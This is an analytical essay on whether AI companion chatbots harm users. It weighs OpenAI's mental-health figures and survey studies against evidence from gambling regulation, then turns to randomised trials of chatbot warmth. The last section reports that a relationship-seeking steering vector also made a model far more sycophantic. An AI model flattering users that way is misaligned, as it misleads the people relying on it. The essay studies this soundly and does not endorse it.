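Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* attributes the figure of 800 million weekly users to Altman. OpenAI counted the 560,000 because their messages showed possible signs of an emergency, whatever they had come for, but the article wrongly describes them as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. One person can appear in more than one row, so the three groups together make up between 0.15% of weekly users (if they overlap completely) and 0.37% (if they do not overlap), or between 1.2 million and 3 million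 people.

Rare signs are hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. Suppose 0.05% of users write about suicidal plans in a given week, and the system catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag 360,000 people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake. The company would then report 0.145%, almost three times the true share. OpenAI did not publish its error rates, so the real numbers could be well below those in the table. They could also be higher, since some people in trouble never mention it to a chatbot. The company expects its methods to change and warns that later estimates may not be comparable.

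### Why a small share fits both accounts

People who attribute the harm to individual vulnerability can emphasize that at least 99.6% of users showed none of these signs in a given week, while those who attribute it to product design can emphasize that more than a million people did. Both are correct, but the share alone can't settle the question because it doesn't show what these people were like before they used ChatGPT. Suppose that 3% of users are severely isolated and that 5% of them show heightened attachment in a given week, while nobody else does. The company would count 0.15% of users, the same share it would expect if every user had a 0.15% chance of showing heightened attachment that week.

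The share of users affected also depends on the period measured. If the same 1.2 million people showed heightened attachment every week, they would make up 0.15% of users over the year. If each user instead had an independent 0.15% chance every week, about 7.5% of users, or 60 million people, would show it at least once in a year. The true figure is probably between these two. OpenAI could narrow the range by checking how many of the accounts it flags one week are flagged again the next, but it published only weekly figures.

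The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because, as OpenAI points out, some people in any large population are in crisis. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots, or compare users of different versions of the same chatbot.

OpenAI compared replies from different versions of its model. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test on emotional reliance, acceptable replies rose from 50% with the previous GPT-5 to 97% with the update. OpenAI had chosen hard cases, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, the differences are large enough to show that two people in the same distress could get very different replies depending on the version. This supports part of the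 product design explanation for harm, but OpenAI did not report whether better replies led to fewer crises among users.

### How many people have an AI companion

Surveys about companionship in general produce much larger numbers. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social ties to AI or uses for it, 180 times OpenAI's share for heightened attachment. The two figures describe different populations, and they can both be right if most people attached to a chatbot do not neglect anything else because of it.

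Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Opinions of these companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

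Most of the young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a companion had at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all respondents had one, and even if everyone else had used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness had led to the use, the use had affected users' social lives, or something else explained both.

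### Character.AI users and their well-being

The most detailed survey of companion users is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The researchers recruited 1,131 American adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. All had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Of these, 237 also provided their chat histories, a total of 464,687 messages.

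The share of them who were companion users depends on the measure. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. Among those who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship, though some of these were role-play and may have been closer to storytelling. A company that asked new users why they had come would miss many who later treat the chatbot as a friend.

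The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and a sense of belonging. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than people who used them just as intensively for other reasons (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap between single people and people in relationships was about the same size in this analysis. Companionship use was also associated with lower well-being when the researchers identified it from users' descriptions or from the chats themselves. Companionship use, age, gender and the other factors in the analysis together explained about 14% of the variation in well-being, so most of the differences between users had other sources.

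Intensive use by itself was associated with higher well-being in the survey data. The intensity scale included emotional connection as well as hours and the number of chatbots, so it may partly have reflected enthusiasm. The chat histories showed no such link.

The difference in well-being between people who came for companionship and other users depended heavily on self-disclosure, meaning how freely people share personal thoughts and feelings. Among users with an average level of disclosure, those who came for companionship scored 0.28 points lower. By the same coefficients, the gap grows to 0.66 points for people one standard deviation above the average and disappears for people one standard deviation below it. But this pattern rests on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main reason, and it was not statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship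 from users' own descriptions.

The content of the chats may partly explain the pattern. Emotional distress came up in 60.8% of the conversations with high disclosure, and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%. People who confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot were probably unhappy before the conversation began.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The chance rose by about three percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size. But the link between companionship use and lower well-being was about as strong for people with many close ties as for people with few. There was also no sign that a chatbot made up for a lack of friends.

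In their published analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that intense chatbot use went with higher well-being on average, and that the association was stronger among people with small networks. They describe this result as a sign that friends matter less to the well-being of heavy users. It does not show that heavy use harms isolated people most. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, the university's own account of the research, instead reports that intense use among people with small networks went with a poor sense of well-being.

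In a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that neuroticism, social network size and problematic use directly predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not. This is closer to what the vulnerability account predicts, although problematic use may result from the product as well as from the person's traits.

### Which came first, loneliness or use

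All of these surveys questioned people only once, which is not enough to show whether chatbots make people lonely. Suppose that 20% of people are lonely, and that half of them take up a companion chatbot but only a quarter of everyone else does. A third of users will be lonely, compared with 14% of non-users, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. If it cures the loneliness of one lonely user in five, 27% of users will still be lonely, almost twice the rate among non-users, so a single survey would make a helpful product look harmful.

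Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered every time. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

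The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more use, but use did not predict a loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore firmer than the evidence for the reverse. However, breakups tended to lower people's sense of connection but did not lead them to use chatbots more, which counts against the idea that loneliness leads to use. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

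In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard from 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of those 439 had stopped using chatbots. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, which suggests that some people come to use chatbots for companionship without setting out to.

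Chatbot use at the start had no direct link with later well-being once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later use. They did find an indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. These effects were very small, at two or three hundredths of a standard deviation. They also depend on comparing use, time with other people and well-being within the second survey, which can't establish which came first. A person who becomes depressed during the year, for example, may see friends less and talk to a chatbot more.

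Another problem is that 63% of participants dropped out. Most of them had left Prolific, but the participants who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who did not return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but this cannot correct for any they did not measure.

Random assignment avoids the question of whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, but results so far are mixed. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) found slightly less loneliness among people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detected no significant effect of the assigned chatbot styles.

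### The scales and the word "addiction"

No diagnostic manual lists a disorder of chatbot use. According to Vasiliu's *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026), researchers have still written at least seven questionnaires to measure it, each supported by only a few studies. Such questionnaires can produce very high rates. In a large sample of Chinese adolescents, 17% counted as dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 33% showed what the researchers called addictive patterns.

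Much of this research is not about companionship. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies, most of them one-off surveys and 20 of them on college or university students. Many of the studies used dependence, addiction and overreliance interchangeably. One from 2025 classes dependence as a kind of behavioural addiction, while another from that year uses "addiction" only for something more severe. In one study, "problematic use" meant cheating and plagiarism.

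Dagnino and colleagues sorted the studies by whether their questions measured compulsive use, the habit of leaving one's thinking to AI, or emotional dependence. A student who cannot start an essay without ChatGPT and a widower who misses his chatbot at night may both count as "AI dependent", though they would need different help. Loneliness was associated with compulsive use and emotional dependence, but it does not appear among the main correlates of leaving one's thinking to AI.

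Vasiliu ranks the terms in a pyramid, with problematic use at the bottom, dependence above it and addiction at the top. The ranking does not quite work, because he defines problematic use by the distress or impairment it involves, but dependence as a felt need that may involve no clear impairment. On those definitions, a contented user who relies on a chatbot every day would rank above someone whose use is harming them.

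Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, built an 18-question scale from the answers of 919 undergraduates. They started from a model of addiction, first developed for gambling, that has six components: salience (the activity dominates a person's life), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Their scale measures salience, mood modification, excessive dependency and functional impairment, but has no separate measure of tolerance, withdrawal or relapse. In a second group of 803 students, daily users scored higher on all four parts, as one would expect whether the product was addictive or just useful.

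Critics object that such scales treat ordinary attachment as a symptom. Someone in a new relationship may think about their partner all day, feel better after every call and find the idea of life without them unbearable. That person would score high on salience and mood modification if the partner's name replaced the chatbot's in the questions. Vasiliu warns against treating normal behaviour as illness, yet he likens the grief of Replika users who lost the app's erotic role-play to withdrawal, when it was at least as much like grief after a breakup. Isbulan and colleagues themselves cite a review that found that the evidence for "ChatGPT addiction" was limited and did not meet the usual criteria.

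The objection is persuasive about attachment but much less so about impairment. People who keep losing sleep or neglecting their work over a habit they have tried to stop have a problem, whatever it is called. The choice of questions also affects the dispute between the two accounts, because lonely and depressed people have the most reason to turn to a chatbot for comfort. A scale that counts seeking comfort as a symptom will therefore make harm look concentrated among them. Questions about lost sleep, missed work and neglected friends would test the two accounts more fairly.

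### What a burden calculation would need

The gambling researchers multiplied the number of people at each level of severity by an average loss of healthy life. Neither number is available for chatbots. A calculation with invented figures, not taken from any source, shows how much the result depends on these two numbers.

Suppose that 1.5 of every 1,000 users are severely attached all year, in line with OpenAI's weekly share, and that each loses 0.44 of a year of healthy life, as much as a problem gambler. Together they lose 0.66 years. Suppose that another 100 use the chatbot for ordinary companionship. If each of them loses about two and a half days of healthy life a year, the two groups lose the same amount in total. If each loses a week, the ordinary users account for about three-quarters of the total loss. If each gains a week from the chatbot's company, the product does more good than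 harm overall, although it still badly hurts the 1.5. None of the surveys above comes close to measuring a gain or loss of that size.

Better figures would require a random sample of users, including people who have quit, rather than students or paid survey-takers. Researchers would also need a list of harms to ask about, which is harder to draw up than it was for gambling. Gamblers can usually tell whether they lost their rent money by gambling, but few people can tell whether a friendship faded because of a chatbot or whether they turned to the chatbot because the friendship was fading. The list would therefore be of little use without a comparison group or repeated surveys. Researchers would also need to measure benefits on the same scale as harms, which was never done in the gambling estimates.

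The best source would be a study linking companies' records to repeated surveys of the same users. Records show who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning, and surveys can show whether that person still sees friends. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a report from a Stanford workshop that Anthropic helped to organise, calls for partnerships between companies and universities because companies hold data that academics need. It treats the net effect of AI companions on individuals and society as an open question.

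## What happened when gambling products were changed

The surveys did not settle whether slot machines cause their players' problems. Researchers can get closer to an answer by altering a machine and watching what players do, or by following a population after its government has altered every machine. If the product account is right, gambling and harm should both fall. It also matters whether heavy players cut back as much as casual ones, and whether players gamble elsewhere instead.

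### How the features work on a player

Players can lose money faster when a game runs faster. The poker machines in the Australian trial described below returned 87.5% of stakes on average and took 3.5 seconds per spin. Someone who bet 20 cents a spin without pausing would make about 1,030 bets an hour and could expect to lose about $26. At five seconds a spin, the expected loss falls to $18. A slower game also gives players more time between bets to decide to stop. The size of the stake matters even more than speed. At 3.5 seconds a spin and the maximum stake of $10, the same player could expect to lose almost $1,300 an hour.

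Near misses exploit the mistaken belief that almost winning is a sign of skill. A darts player who almost hits the target may be improving, but a slot machine picks each result at random, so a near miss has no bearing on the next spin. Losses presented as wins depend on betting on many lines at once. A player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets back eight cents has lost 12 cents, yet the machine may still flash its lights and play music as it would for a win.

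Gambling websites also have their own tricks, which *Sludge, dark patterns and dark nudges* (Newall, 2025) groups under three overlapping terms. Sludge is friction that makes a helpful action harder. British sites used to accept deposits instantly but delay withdrawals for up to several days, during which customers saw a prominent button to cancel the withdrawal and gamble the money. The regulator has since banned this. Dark patterns are deceptive interface designs, including sludge. In an audit of ten sites, seven suggested bets above the minimum, and six set the reminder to take a break to four hours, the longest delay available. Dark nudges are any designs that leave people worse off, including all of the above and the presentation of gambling as harmless fun.

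Researchers know much more about how common these designs are than about how they affect customers. McGarrigle, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Dark patterns in online gambling*, found 16 relevant publications, only one of which reported a field trial with real customers. An audit can show that a site hides its withdrawal page, but not how much more customers lose because of it. Newall himself warns that some designs that look unfair may have trivial effects.

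### The Australian venue trial

In 2000 a licensing board in New South Wales proposed three changes to poker machines: a maximum bet of $1 instead of $10, five seconds per spin instead of 3.5, and no banknotes above $20. Gaming operators paid for a test of all three. *The Assessment of the Impact of the Reconfiguration on Electronic Gaming Machines* (Blaszczynski, Sharpe and Walker, 2001) reported the results. *Structural Changes to Electronic Gaming Machines as Effective Harm Minimization Strategies* (Sharpe, Walker and colleagues, 2005) is a journal article covering the results on players' behaviour.

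A manufacturer supplied otherwise identical machines with every combination of the changes. The researchers placed them in seven hotels and four clubs, watched 779 people gamble with their own money, and then gave them a questionnaire about gambling problems. The comparison between machines uses data from the 210 people who played at least two of the test machines.

| Change to the machine | Playing time | Number of bets | Money lost |
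|---|---|---|---|
| $1 maximum bet | 4.6 minutes less | 11.7 fewer | $5.19 less |
| Five seconds per spin | 2.7 minutes more | 6.7 more | $2.32 less |
| No notes above $20 | 1.5 minutes less | 0.6 fewer | $4.58 less |

Only the differences for the $1 limit were statistically significant. People also smoked and drank less at machines with that limit. Sharpe and colleagues concluded that the $1 limit was the only change likely to help problem gamblers.

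The trial gives weaker support for the limit than that conclusion implies, because players chose their own machines. The clubs had all eight versions side by side, so anyone who wanted to bet $5 a spin could avoid the machines with a $1 limit. If heavy gamblers did this, the limit would have looked effective even if nobody gambled less. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that players may have switched machines, but think it unlikely because similar numbers of people played each version. Even with similar numbers, the $1 machines could have attracted lighter gamblers.

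The trial also had too few problem gamblers to analyse them separately. About 7.5% of problem gamblers usually bet more than a dollar, compared with 2.3% of other players. Sharpe and colleagues infer from this that the limit would mainly affect problem gamblers. But problem gamblers made up a fifth of the sample, so about 55% of the people who usually bet more than a dollar were not problem gamblers.

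The 2001 report also measured how much money each machine took. Refusing large notes cut the take by 42%, more than any other single change, while the $1 limit cut it least. Blaszczynski and colleagues still judged the note limit ineffective, because the use of large notes was not reliably associated with gambling problems and pathological gamblers in focus groups doubted that it would change how they played. But a machine's take is what its players lose, and 42% is a large reduction to disregard. However, players with a $50 note may have used a nearby machine instead, and only a change to every machine in a venue could have ruled that out. Two of the seven hotels left the trial after five days, mainly because they were worried about losing revenue.

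### Slower play and warning messages

The slower machines did not reduce gambling in the trial. Problem gamblers and recreational players both enjoyed them less, and Blaszczynski and colleagues warned that some people might respond by playing for longer. Only 11.6% of players had been betting faster than once every five seconds, so the change affected few of them, and the result is weak evidence of what a larger slowdown would do.

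An earlier laboratory study, Loba and colleagues (2002), did find an effect, as Sharpe and colleagues describe. In it, 31 pathological gamblers and 29 other regular gamblers tried altered versions of a commercial machine. With slower play and no sound, the pathological gamblers reported less enjoyment and excitement than the others. They had more trouble stopping than the others only on the fast version with sound. This is what the interaction view predicts, since the same features more strongly affected people who already had a problem. However, the sample was small, and the players rated their own feelings in a laboratory.

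Few studies since then have examined speed of play. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviewed 55 studies published between 2015 and 2022, and only one of them was about speed. Newall cites preliminary evidence from a real online casino that auto-play, which keeps the reels spinning without a click, probably increases gambling.

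Britain has required online slots to show players how long they have played and how much they have won or lost. McGarrigle and colleagues report that an assessment found fewer sessions of more than an hour. The regulator extended the rule to all online casino games. The display requirement took effect together with a minimum time per spin and a ban on auto-play, so it may not account for all of the drop in long sessions.

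A warning message is cheaper for operators because it does not change the game. In 2014 a group of large British bookmakers began to put the slogan "When the FUN stops, stop" on their advertisements, websites and shops. Newall and colleagues tested it in 2022 in a randomised online experiment. The slogan did not reduce betting while people could see it, and they may even have gambled slightly more than people who saw no message. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence against an immediate benefit from the slogan, but other messages may work better. For example, people understand the odds better when told that a game keeps 10% of the money bet than when told that it pays out 90%. Newall cites an audit of more than 300 online roulette games in Britain, none of which used the clearer wording.

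### Norway removes its slot machines

In the Australian trial, players could move from a machine that refused large notes to one nearby that accepted them. Norway removed that option by changing every machine in the country. In 2005 Norwegians staked 27.8 billion kroner on slot machines, about two-thirds of all the money they staked with licensed operators. The machines stood in grocery stores, shopping centres and bus stations. According to Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, the government had decided to give a state company a monopoly on the machines, and private operators challenged the decision in court. While the case continued, Norway banned note acceptors from July 2006, so players could use only coins. It removed the machines altogether a year later.

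Hansen and Rossow (2010), in *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, examined the ban on banknotes in slot machines using school surveys of about 20,000 teenagers each in 2004, 2005 and 2006. Gambling and gambling problems did not change significantly between the first two surveys. After the ban, teenagers played slot machines 20% less often, the share who played them frequently fell by 26%, and the share with gambling problems fell by 20%. Overall gambling frequency fell by 10%, so teenagers did not make up for the lost slot play with other games.

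This is some of the best evidence for the product account, because the study measured gambling problems and because frequent players cut back too. The flat trend before the ban makes it less likely that gambling was already declining. But Hansen and Rossow had no comparison group in a country that kept its note acceptors, and their last survey came within six months of the ban, too soon to show whether the effect lasted.

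The most active players also cut back after the machines were removed. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 adults who had played electronic gaming machines (EGMs), surveying them once before the removal and once after. Overall, they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems afterwards, and there was no sign of an illegal market or a move to other games. The second survey took place only four months after the removal, so it would have missed any slower shift.

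Separate population surveys by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, were less encouraging. They found gambling problems in 0.7% of people before the removal and 0.8% a year later. This is weak evidence that the removal failed, because surveys of that size could detect a decline only if the share fell by about half. They would have missed a 20% decline like the one among teenagers.

SINTEF's follow-up study, *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits and the influence of the ban* (2009), reports on interviews with 22 former slot machine players with current or past gambling problems. Five had stopped before the machines were removed. Nine stopped or cut back considerably because of the removal, and they typically reported better finances and more time with family and friends. The other eight gambled as much as before or more, on online slots, bingo machines, bingo or internet poker. The interviewees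 had answered newspaper advertisements, so the proportions may not hold for problem gamblers in general, but some heavy players did find a substitute.

According to SINTEF's report, the amount staked on slot machines fell from 23.2 billion kroner to nothing between 2006 and 2008, while the amount staked on other gambling rose from 15.0 billion to 19.0 billion. Even if all of that increase came from former slot players, it replaced only about 17% of the lost turnover. These figures are a rough guide because they leave out foreign websites, where some of the money probably went, and count winnings that players bet again, which inflates the total for fast games such as slots.

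Population surveys suggest that gambling on foreign websites rose only slightly. Engebø and colleagues combined survey answers given by 28,251 Norwegians between 2005 and 2018. Average participation in slot machine gambling fell from 18.7% in 2005–2007 to 1.5% in 2008–2013. Between the same periods, participation rose from 3.6% to 4.2% on foreign websites and from 1.7% to 2.3% in bingo halls. The share who gambled at all fell from 82.1% to 76.3%. These figures show how many people gambled, not how much money they spent, and response rates were low (about 10% in June 2010). Still, errors from low response would have to be very large to hide a mass move to other games.

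From 2009, Norway's state company introduced new gambling terminals, about a fifth as many as before the removal, which required a personal card and enforced a maximum loss. Online games also kept growing for reasons unconnected with the removal. Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems* reports that slot machine players fell from a majority of the gamblers who sought treatment to a third, while the share who bet on sports or played online games rose. The slot players' share could have fallen because fewer of them needed help or because more online gamblers did, so it doesn't show whether the total number of people with gambling problems changed.

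### Britain's stake limits

British betting shops had terminals on which customers could stake up to £100 on roulette every 20 seconds. The limit on the next most popular gambling machines was £2, according to LSHTM's *Betting machine stakes cut to £2* (2018). Players lose an average of one thirty-seventh of their stakes on a roulette wheel with a single zero, so someone who bet the maximum without pausing would lose about £490 an hour on average. With a £2 limit, the figure would be about £10.

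The government began in 2015 with a weaker measure, which required customers who wanted to stake more than £50 to use an account or involve the shop's staff. An analysis of machine data published by GambleAware (2017), a British charity, found that bets above £50 fell but that many players moved to stakes just below it. They also compensated in other ways, and the harm probably stayed much the same. This result counts only against small restrictions that players can easily get around.

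In April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake on the terminals to £2. According to the Gambling Commission, operators kept £624 million from the terminals after paying out winnings in the year to September 2019, 46.4% less than in the year to March 2019. That percentage understates the effect because the two years overlap by six months. The whole drop of about £540 million occurred between April to September 2018 and the same months of 2019. If revenue was spread evenly over the earlier year, it fell by more than 90% once the limit was in force.

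Some of the money moved to other games. GGB News' *U.K. Betting Shops Hit By Stakes Reduction* reports that yield from lower-stakes machine games known as B3 rose by 18.5% to £1.3 billion over the same period. This increase of about £200 million was a little under two-fifths of the fall in yield from the roulette terminals. Total machine yield still fell by 11.8%.

The government had expected more substitution. It estimated that £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion lost on the terminals each year would move to other forms of gambling, The Independent reported. Industry yield excluding lotteries fell by only 1.9%, or about £200 million. This is consistent with that estimate but doesn't confirm it, because online gambling was growing anyway and we can't tell from industry totals whether the extra money came from people who used to play the terminals.

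None of these figures measures how the limit affected harm. The limit directly affected only people who had been staking more than £2, many of whom may have been occasional roulette players. The Gambling Commission warned against treating its data on machine play as a full evaluation of the limit. Heather Wardle, who later led the Lancet Commission, told The Independent shortly before the change that work on an evaluation should have begun months earlier. Less than a year after the limit took effect, the pandemic closed betting shops, which made later comparisons much harder.

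Britain extended stake limits to online slots in 2025. Amusement Network's *UK Gambling Commission Releases Latest Operator Behaviour Data to December 2025* (2026) gives the limits as £5 a spin for all adults from 9 April and £2 for those aged 18 to 24 from 21 May. All online gambling yielded £1.5 billion from October to December 2025, 2% less than a year earlier. This early figure is a poor test of the limits because it includes sports betting, where the yield can swing with match results. People aged 24 and 25 are alike in most ways but face different limits, so researchers could test the limits better by comparing the two groups' losses, gambling problems and use of other products.

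### Tools left to the player

Gambling sites also let customers set deposit limits or bar themselves for a time (self-exclusion). These tools suit the responsible gambling approach because they don't affect anyone who chooses not to use them. Only 16% of online gamblers report having used any such tool, according to McGarrigle and colleagues. Riley and colleagues describe an analysis of almost 50,000 players in which 1.31% had set a voluntary limit. If those players had typical losses and the limits halved them, total losses would fall by less than 1%.

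Reminders help very little. In an Australian experiment, researchers sent messages about deposit limits to about 25,000 customers of betting sites. Of these customers, 0.71% set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who received no message. The rate was about nine times higher, but this amounted to only about 160 extra people. Riley and colleagues partly attribute low uptake to a belief that the tools are for people who already have a problem.

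In the analysis of 50,000 players, heavy gamblers who set a limit reduced their spending more than those who did not, but they may already have decided to gamble less. When another experiment prompted online gamblers to set limits, more of them did so, but their gambling did not fall. This suggests that much of the apparent benefit comes from differences between people who choose to set limits and those who don't.

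Self-exclusion has similar weaknesses. Some studies report fewer gambling problems after six months, but in one multi-venue programme, about a third of participants gambled at a venue they had barred themselves from. Over seven years, more than two-thirds of a group of online poker players returned after their first exclusion. In a randomised trial, a seven-day exclusion reduced cravings but did not change short-term gambling habits. Self-exclusion is still useful for someone who has decided to stop, particularly where one registration covers every operator.

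The field trial that McGarrigle and colleagues found tested the page for setting deposit limits with 45,000 customers of a British operator. Customers set limits 45% lower when a blank box replaced a menu of high suggested amounts. Newall thinks the trial was probably too small to show whether they also gambled less. A limit that falls from £1,000 to £550 makes no difference to someone who deposits £50, but it could matter a lot to a heavy gambler.

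The evidence for mandatory limits is stronger. *Gambling harm prevention and harm reduction in online environments* (Marionneau, Ruohio and Karlsson, 2023) concludes from earlier reviews that mandatory systems are generally more effective than voluntary ones, whose results are inconsistent. Where the law sets no maximum, some operators let customers set limits in the millions of euros. Germany caps deposits at €1,000 a month across all licensed sites combined, so a customer who reaches the cap cannot deposit more at another licensed site.

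### The case against product restrictions

Alex Blaszczynski, who led the Australian trial, argues that researchers blame particular products without considering how much people spend across all of them (Blaszczynski, 2013). He would rather study what leads people to take up several forms of gambling than restrict one form while others can do just as much harm. Norway's experience supports part of this argument. Of the people there who played slot machines or the terminals that replaced them, 92.5% also played other games, so most already had an alternative. But overall gambling still fell, which is hard to explain if players care little which form of gambling they use.

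Substitution depends on what remains available. Italy cut the number of one type of machine by 35% between 2016 and 2019, while the number of a more intensive type rose by 7%, according to *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines*. Finland required players on all of its machines to identify themselves and set limits. *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* found no significant move to online slots or other fast games in sales data from 2019 to 2022, but this result needs some caution because the pandemic disrupted gambling during those years. On this evidence, substitution is common but usually partial, and a regulator who restricts one product should restrict its nearest equivalents at the same time.

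Critics have a stronger case about how researchers measure success. Marionneau and colleagues, who favour stronger regulation, acknowledge that most evaluations measure total gambling or count people above a threshold on a problem gambling scale, and few measure debt, depression or suicidal behaviour. A fall in revenue is good evidence that people lost less money on a product, but weaker evidence of less harm, because the same saving could come from a few people in serious trouble or from many who could easily afford their losses.

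Restrictions also limit people who gamble without problems. The law firm CMS called the £2 limit a "sledgehammer" because the regulator's advice had included options up to £30. The campaigner Zarb-Cousin writes in *Bookies’ warnings to government exposed as false* that bookmakers had warned that 4,500 shops were at risk. About 1,000 had closed by September 2019.

Stake limits, at least, appear to have only modest downsides for players. In the Australian trial, recreational gamblers in hotels found the $1 machines slightly less enjoyable, while problem gamblers there enjoyed them more. Slower machines were less popular with both groups. Marionneau and colleagues cite a survey of 10,200 online gamblers in Sweden, where 95.6% had a positive view of limits and those without gambling problems did not find them inconvenient. However, the survey covered only people who still gambled online, so it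 would have missed anyone the limits had driven away.

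## Randomised trials of chatbot design

In the Australian slot machine trial, players chose their own machines, so heavy gamblers may have avoided the ones with a $1 limit. Chatbot researchers can prevent this by randomly assigning each person a version of the chatbot. If the groups are large enough, they will be about equally lonely, anxious and interested in AI at the start, and any later difference between them must come from the version or from chance.

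The product account predicts that design features measurably affect ordinary users, and random assignment can test this directly. But a trial's result applies only to the versions compared. Comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one shows the effect of warmth, but not whether people would be better off with no chatbot. The result is also an average, which could reflect a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few people.

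### Setting the dose of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied 3,534 British adults. They varied the strength of a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have had experiences of its own and disclosing more about itself over time.

The simplest way to control such behaviour is to give the model written instructions, but a user can undo them by asking the chatbot to act differently. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, models that relied on instructions drifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The researchers therefore altered the model's internal calculations with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards one kind of reply.

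To find the vector, the researchers had language models write friendly and distant replies to the same messages, which gave them about 16,000 pairs. A training procedure then searched for numbers that made the friendly replies more likely when added to the model's calculations, and the distant replies more likely when subtracted. Steering changes *h*, the numbers the model has computed partway through its work, to *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector and λ is the dose. The model behaves as usual at 0, and is warmest at 1 and coldest at −1. The method needs access to a model's inner workings, so they used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta that is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

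In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the replies as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the main trial used. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of relationship-seeking from those of sycophancy.

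For the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ between −1 and 1. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or debated British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence.

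### Enjoyment falls, attachment grows

The main comparison sets the two warm versions (λ of 0.5 and 1) against the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

| Participants' ratings, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.40 points higher |
| How likeable it was | 5.44 points higher |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.04 points higher |
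| Feeling understood and connected | 10.34 points higher |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.71 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.83 points higher |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | 14.48 points higher |

These results count against the view that design has little effect on ordinary users, because the participants were a broad sample of adults randomly assigned to different versions. The effects are mostly modest, though. The cold versions were also colder than a typical commercial chatbot, so switching from an ordinary assistant to a warmer one might make less difference.

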